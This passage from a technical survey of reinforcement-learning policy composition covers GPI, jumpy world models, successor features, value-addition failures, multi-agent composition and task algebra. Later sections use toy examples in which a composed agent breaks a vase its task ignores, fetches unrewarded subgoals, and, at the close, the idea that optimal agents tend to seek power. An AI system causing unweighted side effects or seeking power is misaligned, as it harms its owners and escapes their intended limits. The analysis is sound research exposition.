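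While the agent follows policy k, either the task can stop or the agent can switch. It continues with policy k with probability $\beta_k = \gamma(1-\alpha_k)$, which takes the place of γ in the predictions for that policy. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Starting from the current state and a candidate action, sample a state S₁ from policy 1's model.
2. Let policy 2 choose an action in S₁, sample S₂ from its model, and continue in this way to the last policy.
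3. Look up the reward in each sampled state and add them up with the weights below.

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r(S_k), \qquad w_k = (1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_{k-1})\,c_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the probability that the task stops before the agent switches away from policy k, given that the agent has started it. The weight $w_k$ is therefore the probability that the task stops while the agent is following policy k. For two policies with γ = 0.9 and α = 1/9, β₁ is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, so the estimate is 5r(S₁) + 5r(S₂). If the models are exact, averaging this estimate over many samples gives the correct value.

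Unlike option models, jumpy world models contain no rewards, so the agent can reuse them for any known or learned reward function. The drawback is that a sequence cannot include a rule such as "switch at the doorway", although replanning at every step can partly compensate for this.

Farebrother and colleagues let each policy in the sequence have its own switching probability, and showed that several familiar methods are special cases:

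| Switching probabilities | What the agent compares | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | Sequences of single actions | Action-level planning |
| First 1, the rest 0 | One action, then one policy forever | GPI |
| All equal, between 0 and 1 | Sequences of policies with the same average duration | Geometric GPI |
| Different values between 0 and 1 | Sequences of policies with different average durations | CompPlan |

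Another way to look further ahead is to plan several individual actions with a learned model, then apply GPI in the states they lead to. *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre et al., 2023) found that this consistently outperformed ordinary GPI, even with errors in the model and the policy values.

### What geometric GPI guarantees

Thakoor and colleagues proved that geometric GPI does at least as well from every state as every sequence it compares. If it never does better than the best of them, it is optimal. The theorem assumes exact values and requires that any set of sequences containing "A, then B, then C" also contain "B, then C" and "C".

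The condition matters because the agent may switch to the next policy after one step of a sequence. Until it switches, the whole sequence still lies ahead. Afterwards only the remainder does, and the agent can compare this remainder with its alternatives only if the set includes it.

In the counterexample, an agent makes three left-or-right choices. The set contains a single sequence, "left, left, right", which switches after every step and earns 1. Replacing the first step with "right" would earn 2, so the agent goes right. It should then go left and right, but it can only restart the full sequence, with or without replacing the first step. With two choices left, that means "left, left", which earns −1, or "right, left", which earns 0. The agent goes right again and earns 0, less than the original sequence. Adding the sequence's remainders, "left, right" and "right", to the set raises the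 agent's return to 2.

The set of all sequences of a given length meets the condition, because repeating the last policy doesn't change the behaviour. For example, "B, then C" is the same as "B, then C, then C".

In a four-room grid with the goal in a corner, Thakoor and colleagues used four policies that each always move in one direction. Sequences of three policies were enough to find the best action in the vast majority of states. Sequences also help within a single task, where GPI over an agent's earlier policies adds nothing to ordinary policy improvement. Starting from a random policy, an agent that considered longer sequences needed fewer rounds of improvement to become optimal, but each round took more computation. Sequences of two policies needed the least computation overall.

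The larger experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that could walk up, down, left or right. The targets always lay in roughly diagonal directions, where any single policy performs worst. GPI reached the target in about half the episodes, while an agent using sequences of two policies reached it in nearly all of them. In 50.8% of episodes only the agent with sequences succeeded, and in 0.4% only GPI did.

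The researchers had trained the four walking policies together, switching between them often and at random. In preliminary experiments, policies each trained only on their own experience usually combined poorly, presumably because they had little training in taking over in the middle of another policy's movement.

### Jumpy world models with many policies

The 2022 robot experiment used four policies, in sequences of two. In February 2026, Farebrother and colleagues extended the approach to sequences of up to 24 policies and to predictions up to 25 times further ahead. Each of their policies heads for a given goal state, so choosing a subgoal means choosing a policy. For each kind of policy, a single network makes the predictions for all goals and timescales.

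The network learns from recorded data, partly by predicting the next state and partly by matching its own prediction from that state, so errors can build up over long horizons. To limit them, Farebrother and colleagues also trained long-range predictions to agree with chains of shorter ones. With one kind of policy in the largest maze, this reduced prediction error by 28%, and fewer predictions passed through walls. But it improved planning success by only about 5% on average, because the planner mostly relies on predictions 50 to 100 steps ahead, which were already good enough.

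The planner cannot try every subgoal, so it draws candidate sequences from the jumpy world model, typically 256 in mazes and 1,024 when moving cubes. It estimates the value of each candidate, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again at the next step. The 2022 theorem does not cover this procedure, which uses learned models and only a random sample of sequences.

They tested the planner on 35 tasks from OGBench, a standard benchmark. In some, a simulated ant has to cross a medium, large or giant maze. In others, a robot arm has to move between one and four cubes. They compared five kinds of base policy:

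- Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GC-BC) imitates recorded actions that led towards a goal.
- Hierarchical flow behaviour cloning (HFBC) also imitates the data, but one network picks a nearby subgoal and another heads for it.
- GC-TD3 learns the values of its own policy and uses them to improve it.
- GC-1S works like GC-TD3 but learns the values of the behaviour in the data.
- Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns to distinguish states that follow an action from randomly chosen ones.

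The table shows success rates for each policy alone and then with planning, with the planning results averaged over three training runs of the jumpy world model:

| Base policy | Large maze | Giant maze | Two cubes | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-BC | 0.18 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.76 |
| HFBC | 0.78 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.24 → 0.67 |
| GC-TD3 | 0.23 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.12 → 0.82 | 0.00 → 0.57 |
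| GC-1S | 0.21 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.60 |
| CRL | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.16 → 0.29 | 0.02 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.39 |

On four cubes, GC-BC never succeeded alone but did best with planning. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that how well a policy scores alone is a poor guide to how well it composes. The cube results support this strongly. The maze results support it less strongly, because HFBC and CRL were the best policies in all three mazes, both alone and with planning.

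In the giant maze, planning barely helped the other three policies. This may be because a policy that cannot head for a distant goal also produces poor subgoals on the way there. That can't be the whole explanation, because drawing subgoals from the recorded data instead didn't help the three policies either. Planning also worsened performance on a few tasks. In one task in the medium maze, GC-TD3's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

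To find out where the gains came from, Farebrother and colleagues compared the planner with GPI, which used the same jumpy models, and with action-level planning, which used a one-step model of the same design. Averaged over the policies and the long tasks, planning over sequences had a relative advantage of 89% over GPI and 201% over action-level planning. The comparison with GPI is more informative here because both methods could choose among the same policies, but only the planner could plan to switch later.

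Some details of the planner strongly affected particular policies. Planning only every fifth step saved computation and usually reduced success only slightly, but CRL's success rate on four cubes fell from 39% to zero. HFBC's results depended on where its subgoals came from. On four cubes, it succeeded 67% of the time with subgoals from the recorded data but only 9% with subgoals from its own predicted path to the goal. In the giant maze, it did better with subgoals from its predicted path, succeeding 79% of the time compared with 35% for subgoals from the data.

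The experiments also compared planning over HFBC policies with HIQL and SHARSA, which train a high-level policy to choose subgoals. In the giant maze, the planner succeeded 79% of the time, HIQL 65% and SHARSA 56%. On four cubes, the success rates were 67%, 0% and 9%, respectively. In the two smaller mazes, HIQL did about as well as the planner. Part of the planner's lead on four cubes came from the base policy, since HFBC alone did better there than either baseline. In the giant maze, HFBC alone did worse than both, so planning accounts for the lead.

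The task specifies only the final goal, but the planner chooses intermediate states as subgoals because it calculates that they make that goal easier to reach. These subgoals aren't entirely new to the agent, since its policies had already learned to reach goals drawn from the same data. Planning puts those goals into a useful order.

### Tasks with several stages

In a task such as "A, then B, but never C", reaching B is worth something only if the agent has already reached A. A finite-state automaton, which is a small set of states with rules for moving between them, can track the agent's progress. For this task, the automaton starts in "nothing done", moves to "A done" when the agent reaches A, and then to "finished" when the agent reaches B. If the agent enters C before finishing, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

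In *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024) use successor features to solve complex tasks. They give each place that matters, called an exit state, a feature that is 1 when the agent arrives there and 0 otherwise. A policy's successor features then describe how likely the agent is to arrive at each exit next, discounted for the time taken.

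The agent must then work out how much each arrival is worth at each stage of the task. Let $w_j(u)$ be the value of arriving at exit $e_j$ when the automaton is in state u, and let u′ be the automaton's state after that arrival. If the arrival completes the task, $w_j(u)$ is 1. Otherwise, it is the value of continuing from there:

$$w_j(u) = \max_{a,\pi}\; \psi^\pi(e_j,a)\cdot w(u')$$

The agent starts with every other weight at 0 and repeats this update until the weights stop changing. Between exits, it acts by GPI with the weights for the current automaton state. The weights therefore change during the task, as with an option keyboard, but the agent computes them instead of training a meta-policy.

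Suppose two places count as A. The first is 3 steps from the start and 9 steps from B, while the second is 5 steps from the start and 3 steps from B. With γ = 0.9, and no discount on an arrival after a single step, arriving at the first is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43 and arriving at the second is worth 0.9² = 0.81. From the start, heading for the first is worth 0.9² × 0.43 = 0.35 and heading for the second is worth 0.9⁴ × 0.81 = 0.53. The agent heads for the second A, even though it is farther away, because its weight for each A includes the value of going on to B. Plain GPI with a reward only for B could not account for the order of the visits.

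Kuric and colleagues proved that this method is optimal for any automaton over the same exits if the library contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the exits (a convex coverage set). The result also holds when actions have random effects. The agent must know the automaton and which exits count towards each of its steps.

One policy per exit is enough in a deterministic environment but can fail in a random one, as Kuric and colleagues show with a small grid called *Double Slit*. The agent drifts right towards two goals, either of which completes the task, while a random wind blows it up or down by as much as three cells. The best strategy is to keep heading right and commit to one goal as late as possible. A policy trained for one goal commits to it immediately, but a convex coverage set also contains a policy that is indifferent between the two. With a reward of −1 per step, the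 agent with the full set averaged a return of −19.7, compared with −22.7 for the Logical Options Framework, an earlier method with one option per goal.

Another comparison of the Logical Options Framework and the method with successor features used a delivery grid and an office grid. The tasks included visiting places in a fixed order, visiting either of two places before another, and visiting two places in any order before a third. Both methods found optimal solutions in the delivery grid. The office has two places for each type of errand. When the agent had to collect coffee and mail there in either order and then go to an office, the Logical Options Framework took an unnecessarily long route, while the method with successor features found the shortest one.

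Planning was also faster because the agent updates values only at the exits. In the delivery grid, with 4 exits and 15 policies, one round takes 60 comparisons per automaton state. The Logical Options Framework updates all 225 grid states for each of its 4 options, for a total of 900 comparisons.

Most of the work comes earlier, in building the convex coverage set, which can become very large because the method needs a feature for every exit. When there are many exits, Kuric and colleagues suggest either learning only part of the set, with a bounded loss in performance, or dividing the environment into smaller regions with fewer exits.

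## How a composition can be worse than its parts

With exact values, an agent that uses GPI does at least as well on a new task as it would by following any single policy in its library. An agent that adds the policies' values instead of comparing them has no such guarantee. GPI's guarantee covers only the features with nonzero weight in the task, and it assumes a single agent in an environment whose dynamics stay fixed. Outside these limits, a combination of good subpolicies can do worse than one of them alone.

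### Adding the values of separate skills

An obvious way to pursue two goals at once is to learn action values for each goal, add them, and take the action with the highest total. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies agents of this kind, with a separate subagent for each reward function and a central arbitrator that chooses the action. The whole agent ends up with an optimal policy if the subagents learn with a rule called Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they use the better-known Q-learning.

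To update an action's value, Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. For a subagent that uses Q-learning, "best" means best for its own reward, so its values assume that it will choose all later actions, even though the arbitrator chooses them.

Adding is exact if all the values refer to the same policy. When the reward is $r_1 + r_2$, the return is the sum of two returns, so $Q^\pi = Q_1^\pi + Q_2^\pi$ for any fixed π. (Successor features use the same fact when they add up predictions about one policy.) The error appears when each term assumes its own best policy, because

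$$\max_a Q_1(s,a) + \max_a Q_2(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \left[\,Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)\,\right]$$

On the left, each skill can pick a different action, but the agent can take only one.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show that this can paralyse an agent. Suppose an agent can achieve goal 1, achieve goal 2, or wait. Achieving either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, each skill values waiting at 0.9, because it would achieve its own goal one step later:

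| Action | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | Sum | Value under GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Achieve goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

An agent that adds the values waits. On the next step it faces the same values, so it waits forever and earns nothing, although either skill alone would have earned 1. Waiting has strictly the highest sum, so a different tie-breaking rule would not help. This happens whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ is larger than both $r_1$ and $r_2$. With equal rewards, that means any γ above 0.5, and with rewards of 3 and 1, any γ above 0.75. GPI avoids this because each value it compares belongs to a policy that the agent could follow.

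An agent can also get stuck when reaching one goal doesn't rule out the others. Suppose three fruits lie two steps away, to the north, east and west, with a wall to the south. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so the sum of their values is $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$, or 2.36 at γ = 0.9. Bumping into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away, for a higher sum of $3\gamma^2$, or 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. In other cases it may wander around a group of states without committing to a goal.

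Laroche and colleagues tested this in *Pac-Boy*, a maze game with two ghosts and up to 75 fruits, where the agent had a separate value function for each possible fruit position. With γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it was near-optimal, because distant fruits hardly affected the sum of the values and it went for the closest ones.

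Laroche and colleagues proved that the agent cannot get stuck if moves are deterministic and reversible, rewards are never negative, and the discount factor γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3. The agent also cannot get stuck if no action is ever worse for any goal than losing a turn. That can hold when scheduling resources, but not in navigation, where a step towards one place is often a step away from another. Neither condition makes the resulting policy optimal.

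The more general remedy, which is also behind the Sarsa result, is for each skill to learn the value of the combined policy instead of its own. Laroche and colleagues proved that this leads to the optimal policy if every skill has access to the full state. In *Pac-Boy*, where each skill had access to only part of the state, the agent was still near-optimal at γ = 0.9. It also coped better with noisy rewards than the agent with γ = 0.4, even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance. The drawback is that changing the weights on the goals changes the combined policy, so the skills have to relearn their values and the agent can no longer act zero-shot.

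*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* (Liu and Ahmad, 2023) contrasts this kind of error with GPI's. Adding the best prediction for each feature overestimates the return when the agent can't accomplish all the subtasks together. GPI tends to underestimate the return, because it assumes the agent will follow only one policy from then on. The underestimate is much less dangerous because, by the GPI theorem, the agent will collect at least the value it computed, whereas an agent that adds the best predictions may collect nothing.

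The additive rule needs each option's value only under that option's own cumulant, so d options require d value functions instead of the d² that the option keyboard needs for GPI. But it performed worse than GPI on the four-legged robot. The additive rule was designed for entropy-regularised agents, which earn a bonus for acting randomly, so Barreto and colleagues also trained keyboards of that type and kept the one on which the additive rule did best. GPI still outperformed it, possibly because the robot seemed to make better progress in the intended directions with GPI.

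### When arithmetic on values is exact

In some restricted classes of problems, an agent can combine optimal values and get exactly the right answer. One class is linearly solvable problems, where the agent pays a cost for departing from a default way of acting. The exponential of the optimal value then satisfies a linear equation, so solutions add up in that form. For two tasks with the same dynamics and the same set of final states,

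$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \log\left(w_1 e^{V_1(s)} + w_2 e^{V_2(s)}\right)$$

is the optimal value of the task whose final rewards combine by the same formula. Todorov showed this in 2009, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) recount in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. With values of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5, the result is 1.62, between the average and the maximum. The formula acts as a soft "or", since a state is valuable if it is good for either task.

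*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives exact rules for combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not". The tasks share deterministic transitions, have no discounting, and differ only in which final states the agent should reach. Ordinary value functions aren't enough, because they describe only the best goal from each state. If two tasks share a goal but each also has a closer goal of its own, neither value function contains information about the shared one.

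The agent therefore learns an extended value for every goal g, with a large penalty for ending up at a different goal. "Or" takes the larger of two extended values, and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" subtracts the task's extended value from the sum of two others, one for a task where every goal is wanted and one for a task where none is. For example, suppose each step costs 0.1, a wanted goal gives 2 and an unwanted goal gives 0. The agent is 3 steps from A, 14 from B and 3 from C:

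| Goal | Task 1: A or B | Task 2: B or C | Both tasks ("and") | Average | Not task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| C | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The "and" rule sends the agent to B, the only goal that satisfies both tasks. Averaging, which earlier work used as an approximation to "and", sends it to A or C. The agent goes to C for "not task 1".

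Each goal in the table has only two possible values, one for when the agent should reach it and one for when it shouldn't. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) builds on this so that an agent needs to learn extended values for only two tasks, one where every goal is wanted and one where none is. The agent can then assemble the values for any other task by looking up the right entry for each goal. The original method trained on a number of base tasks that grew with the logarithm of the number of goals, but the additional tasks did not improve performance in the paper's experiments.

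The shortcut works in a deterministic environment because the best route to a goal doesn't depend on which other goals are wanted. When transitions are random, the best route can depend on the other goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which each set of wanted goals may need its own policy, and twenty goals have more than a million such sets. The windy grid in *Double Slit* has the same difficulty on a small scale. The counterexample is a worst case, though, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that with random transitions and denser rewards, their composed policies were still optimal or very close to it.

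Adamczyk and colleagues drop these restrictions, allowing random transitions and any bounded rewards, and settle for bounds on the optimal value. One side of each bound comes directly from the old values:

| Reward in the new task | Optimal value in the new task |
|---|---|
| Largest of the old rewards ("or") | At least the largest old value |
| Smallest of the old rewards ("and") | At most the smallest old value |
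| Negative of an old reward ("not") | At least the negative of the old value |
| Weighted sum with non-negative weights | At most the same weighted sum of old values |

To get the other bound, the agent has to learn the value of an additional task. If the two bounds are close together, acting on the combined values is nearly optimal. Adamczyk and colleagues also use the bounds during training to clip estimates that are too high or too low, which helps the agent learn faster.

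The last row of the table applies to the agent that waits forever. Its sum of 1.8 for waiting is a valid upper bound on the true value of 0.9, and its sum of 1 for achieving a goal is exact. So an upper bound can hold for every action and still be highest for the worst one, if it is much looser for that action than for the others.

Divergence correction, the method in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, corrects this looseness by learning the gap between the combined value and the true one. Subtracting the gap makes the bound exact. But the gap depends on the weights the agent uses to mix the tasks, and Barreto and colleagues note that optimal performance requires knowing those weights in advance.

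### Side effects that the task weights leave out

GPI's guarantee covers only the weighted sum of features that the agent maximises. The combined policy may therefore produce outcomes that have no weight in that sum, even if every policy in the library happened to avoid them.

Suppose an agent has one policy that fetches a letter and another that walks to the mailbox by the shortest route. Three corridors connect the start, the letter and the mailbox. The letter is 3 steps from the start and the mailbox is 4. The corridor from the letter to the mailbox is 6 steps long, and an agent walking along it knocks over a vase on the third step. When run from the start, neither policy goes near the vase.

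The new task gives a reward of 1 for picking up the letter and 1 for reaching the mailbox, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, fetching the letter is worth 0.81 at the start and walking to the mailbox 0.73, so GPI fetches the letter first. The first policy then has nothing left to collect, and the agent compares two ways of continuing with the second:

| First action at the letter, then the mailbox policy | Mailbox | Vase broken | Value if the vase has no weight | Value if the vase has a weight of −1 |
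|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the corridor with the vase | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.59 | −0.22 |
| Back towards the start | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Without a weight for the vase, the agent takes the shorter corridor and breaks the vase. Its return from the start is 1.24, more than either policy would earn alone, as the theorem guarantees. But if the agent's owner minds the broken vase as much as they value the letter, the result is worth 1.24 − 0.59 = 0.65. By that measure, the composed agent does worse than either of its policies.

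If the vase has a feature with a weight of −1, GPI sends the agent back through the start. The agent reaches the mailbox one step later and leaves the vase intact, for a return of 1.20. This remedy requires somebody to think of the vase, and accurate predictions for the mailbox policy when it starts from the letter. Testing each policy from the places where the others finish would be more informative than testing it from its usual starting point, which would not have revealed the problem.

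Constrained GPI constrains value estimates rather than behaviour, so it is a less direct solution than its name suggests. Adamczyk and colleagues describe this 2022 method as deriving lower and upper bounds on the new task's optimal value and making GPI respect them. It transferred knowledge more successfully than ordinary GPI. The bounds can rule out an impossibly high estimate, but they apply only to the value of the specified task, so they don't protect the vase if that task gives it no weight.

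Risk-aware GPI addresses a different problem, namely uncertain returns. Instead of the expected return, the agent can maximise the entropic utility

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]$$

where a negative β makes it averse to risk. A route that yields 3 or −1 with equal probability has an expected return of 1, but with β = −1 its utility is −0.33, so the agent would prefer a certain return of 0.8.

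GPI's guarantee still holds for a risk-averse agent in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so the composed policy has at least as high a utility as every policy in the library. The proof only requires that raising the utility of what comes next never lowers the utility of the current action. Risk aversion could protect a vase that has a negative reward weight and breaks only some of the time. If the vase has no weight, breaking it adds no variation to the return, and the risk-averse agent knocks it over too.

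### Teams whose members compose separately

In a team, each agent's teammates are part of its environment, so an agent's predictions may become wrong when its teammates change their behaviour. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* proves that this can break the GPI guarantee for teams of any size, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions.

The proof uses a task with two agents and two stages. The agents' first actions determine which rewards are available in the second stage:

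| | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second stage, if the first actions matched | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second stage, if they differed | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library contains two joint policies. In both, agent 1 starts with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1. In the better one, both agents then take action 0, for a total of 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. The other earns 213.

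Now each agent applies GPI separately. Agent 1 expects 33 + 101 = 134 from action 0, assuming that agent 2 will choose action 1 as it does in the library. Agent 2 expects 56 + 119 = 175 from action 0 and 153 from action 1. Both therefore choose action 0. Because their actions match, agent 1 can earn only 60 in the second stage instead of 101, and the team's total is 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268.

The abstract of *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* describes such a result as worse than every policy in the library. The example shows a weaker failure, since its total of 268 is below one policy's 287 but above another's 213. This still breaks the guarantee of at least 287. A single controller choosing both agents' actions by GPI would reach 321, the best possible total, so the failure comes from the agents choosing separately.

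Separate composition is safe again under two conditions:

- **The choices fit together.** When each agent picks its own best action, the result must be a best joint action.
- **The predictions stay valid.** Each agent's successor features must still be correct after its teammates have recombined their policies.

In the example, the agents' individually best actions would be compatible if the values were correct, but agent 1's prediction of 134 is out of date. Predictions stay valid automatically if no agent affects what happens to another and each agent's features depend only on its own state and actions, as with robots working in separate rooms.

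A team can also avoid the problem by using synchronized composition, in which all agents follow whichever joint policy has the highest value in the current state. Every agent's teammates then behave as they did when it learned its predictions, and if the values are correct, the team never does worse than its best joint policy. However, the team can't handle a task that gives different agents different goals unless a stored joint policy already does so.

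The third approach is a learned composer. One network predicts each agent's successor features given its teammates' task weights, and another learns from the team's rewards which library policy each agent should follow. The composer is trained once, in advance, like the meta-policy in Option Keyboard Basis.

The first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid where two agents collected resources for 40 steps. When both headed for the same cell, a collision occurred with a set probability and cost them 2 points. The table shows the team's return when both agents wanted the same region:

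| Collision probability | Separate composition | Synchronized composition | Learned composer | Retraining for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.25 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Separate composition performed best without collisions, but its return fell steeply as collisions became more likely. With five agents, it dropped to −37.0 when collisions were certain, compared with 47.3 for synchronized composition and 66.3 for the learned composer. When two agents had different target regions, they never collided, and separate composition earned about 38, compared with about 23 for synchronized composition.

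These results don't isolate the mechanism in the proof. The collision penalty was not among the features, so the agents would have underestimated it even if they had predicted their teammates perfectly. Part of the collapse therefore comes from a missing feature, as in the vase example.

The same missing feature also made synchronized composition fail. Adding a joint policy that sent both agents to the contested cell raised the team's return from 31.5 to 38.7 when there were no collisions. When collisions were certain, the return fell to 7.1, although the library still contained a policy worth 31.2. The successor features didn't account for collisions, so the joint policy had the highest predicted return and the team followed it. Synchronized composition is safe only if the features capture everything in the reward, although the paper calls it "unconditionally safe".

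The larger experiment controlled traffic signals at 196 intersections on a grid modelled on Manhattan. The features measured queues, waiting times, pressure (another measure of congestion) and speed. In one task all intersections had the same weights, and in the other each had its own:

| Task | Method | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Separate composition | 2009 | 368 | 10.4 |
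| Same weights | Synchronized composition | 1993 | 356 | 12.0 |
| Same weights | Learned composer | 2165 | 518 | 6.6 |
| Different weights | Separate composition | 1515 | 337 | 8.6 |
| Different weights | Synchronized composition | 1527 | 352 | 8.5 |
| Different weights | Learned composer | 1650 | 483 | 5.5 |

Traffic backs up from one intersection to the next, which violates the condition that predictions stay valid and so removes the guarantee. Separate composition still did about as well as synchronized composition, so a team can violate the condition without doing badly.

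Synchronized composition also fell short of its guarantee. On the task with shared weights, its return was 2032 with a single joint policy in the library and 1993 with five. With exact values, the larger library could not have lowered the return. The learned composer did better than both fixed rules on each task, probably because it learns from the rewards the team receives and can correct for wrong predictions.

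## How composed agents come to pursue unrewarded subgoals

The letter-carrying agent broke the vase by accident, because its shortest route passed it. A composed agent can also take a detour to reach a state that its task does not reward, if that state makes a later reward possible. Whether it does so depends largely on how far ahead its composition method looks.

### A key, a door and two policies

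The following example is an original calculation, not a published experiment. Five cells in a line are numbered from −2 to +2. The agent picks up a key by entering cell −2. Entering cell +2 with the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while entering it without the key does nothing. There are no other rewards. The agent starts in cell 0 without the key, and γ is 0.9.

Its library contains two policies. The key policy earned reward in training for reaching the key, so it walks left to cell −2 and stays there. The rightward policy always walks right. It trained only in episodes that began with the key in hand, so it never had to fetch the key.

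In cell 0, GPI assigns both actions a value of 0. If the agent follows the key policy after its first step, it ends up standing at the key. If it follows the rightward policy, it reaches the door without the key. The agent needs both policies, but GPI evaluates each action as if the agent will follow only one of them afterward. If the agent breaks ties by going right, it walks to the door and stays there.

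In cell −1, however, which is next to the key, GPI goes left and picks it up. The rightward policy then reaches the door in four more steps. The reward arrives on the fifth step, so going left is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, while going right is worth 0. GPI would make the same choice even if the library contained only the rightward policy, in which case no policy would ever have fetched a key and no training task would have rewarded one.

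This requires accurate predictions for a situation outside the rightward policy's training. A network trained only on episodes where the agent has the key may make the same predictions when the agent doesn't have it. The estimated value of going right from cell 0 would then be 0.9, and the agent would go straight to a locked door.

Further rounds of policy improvement let the agent fetch the key from farther away. The agent can learn the values of its GPI policy and add that policy to the library. Cell −1 is then worth 0.656, so going left from cell 0 is worth 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, and an agent starting at cell 0 fetches the key. With another round, the agent also fetches it from cell +1, and with one more, from cell +2. But each round requires more learning, so the agent is no longer acting zero-shot.

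Planning can lead the agent to fetch the key first without these extra rounds. Suppose each policy becomes an option that ends when the agent reaches the key or the door. Given accurate option models, fetching the key first is worth 0.9² × 0.9³ = 0.590. If the agent goes right first, it walks to the door, back to the key and to the door again, so the reward arrives on the tenth step and is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Planning with random switching also favours the key. If the agent switches from the key policy to the rightward policy with probability 0.5 at each step, going left is worth about 0.27 and going right about 0.05.

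With the option keyboard, the agent can reach the key by changing its goal. If the features are keys and opened doors, the task weights are (0, 1), and using them leads to the same tie as before. A meta-policy that has learned from rewards for opening the door can instead output (1, 0) until the agent has the key and (0, 1) afterwards. With weights (1, 0), going left from cell 0 is worth 0.9 discounted keys and going right is worth 0.73, so the agent goes left.

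### Four routes to the key

An agent can *inherit* the subgoal from a policy in its library. Suppose one of those policies was trained on the whole task, with a reward only for opening the door. That policy already learned to fetch the key through ordinary reinforcement learning. Composition only carries the subgoal over to a new task, such as one with a different reward behind the door.

A composed agent can also reuse a subgoal that earned reward in its own right during training. For example, the planner uses the key policy to open a door that played no part in that policy's training. The new task doesn't reward the key, but a training task did, so this is not an unrewarded subgoal in the strict sense. The same is true of the intermediate goals in Farebrother and colleagues' planner.

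Composition adds something new when the agent discovers the subgoal. With only the rightward policy in its library, the agent in cell −1 takes a key that no training task rewarded. A planner can make such discoveries from farther away. If an agent has a policy for reaching a charger in the key's cell, following that policy also picks up the key, and a planner with accurate models will find that going to the charger and then the door earns the reward. The composed agent can do this on its first attempt at the new task, while an agent trained on that task from scratch could learn to fetch the key only after opening the door by luck.

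Finally, an agent can keep pursuing a subgoal that has stopped being useful. Suppose the library contains only the policy learned for the whole task, and someone then unlocks the door permanently. Walking right from cell 0 would now be worth 0.9. But GPI evaluates each step as if the agent will follow its old policy afterwards, and that policy would turn back for the key. GPI therefore values going right at 0.478 and going left at 0.590, so the agent fetches a key it doesn't need, even though every value it compares is exact. Adding the rightward policy to the library solves the problem.

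The methods differ in which of these routes they allow:

| Method | Inherits | Reuses | Discovers | Keeps a useless subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI with the task's weights | Yes | Within one action of a policy that can use it | Within one action, plus one per round of improvement | If every policy in the library makes the detour |
| Option keyboard | Yes | Yes, after the meta-policy learns to | Yes, if its features and policies lead there | If the meta-policy stops learning |
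| Planning over options | Yes | Yes | Yes, if single actions are available or an option leads there | If its models are out of date |
| Planning over sequences of policies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a policy passes through it | If its predictions are out of date |
| Adding values | Yes | If somebody gives the subgoal a weight | Within one action | If that weight remains |

Adding values can make the last problem especially persistent. Suppose the key skill earns 1 for every step that ends in the key's cell, rather than once for picking up the key. For an agent that has just taken the key, staying put has a combined value of 10.66, compared with 9.73 for setting off towards the door, so the agent never leaves.

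### Power and the number of options

A key is useful for anything behind a locked door, so an agent might fetch one on many different tasks. This suggests a more general possibility, that agents tend to move to wherever they can still do the most. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved several theorems about this. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions R:

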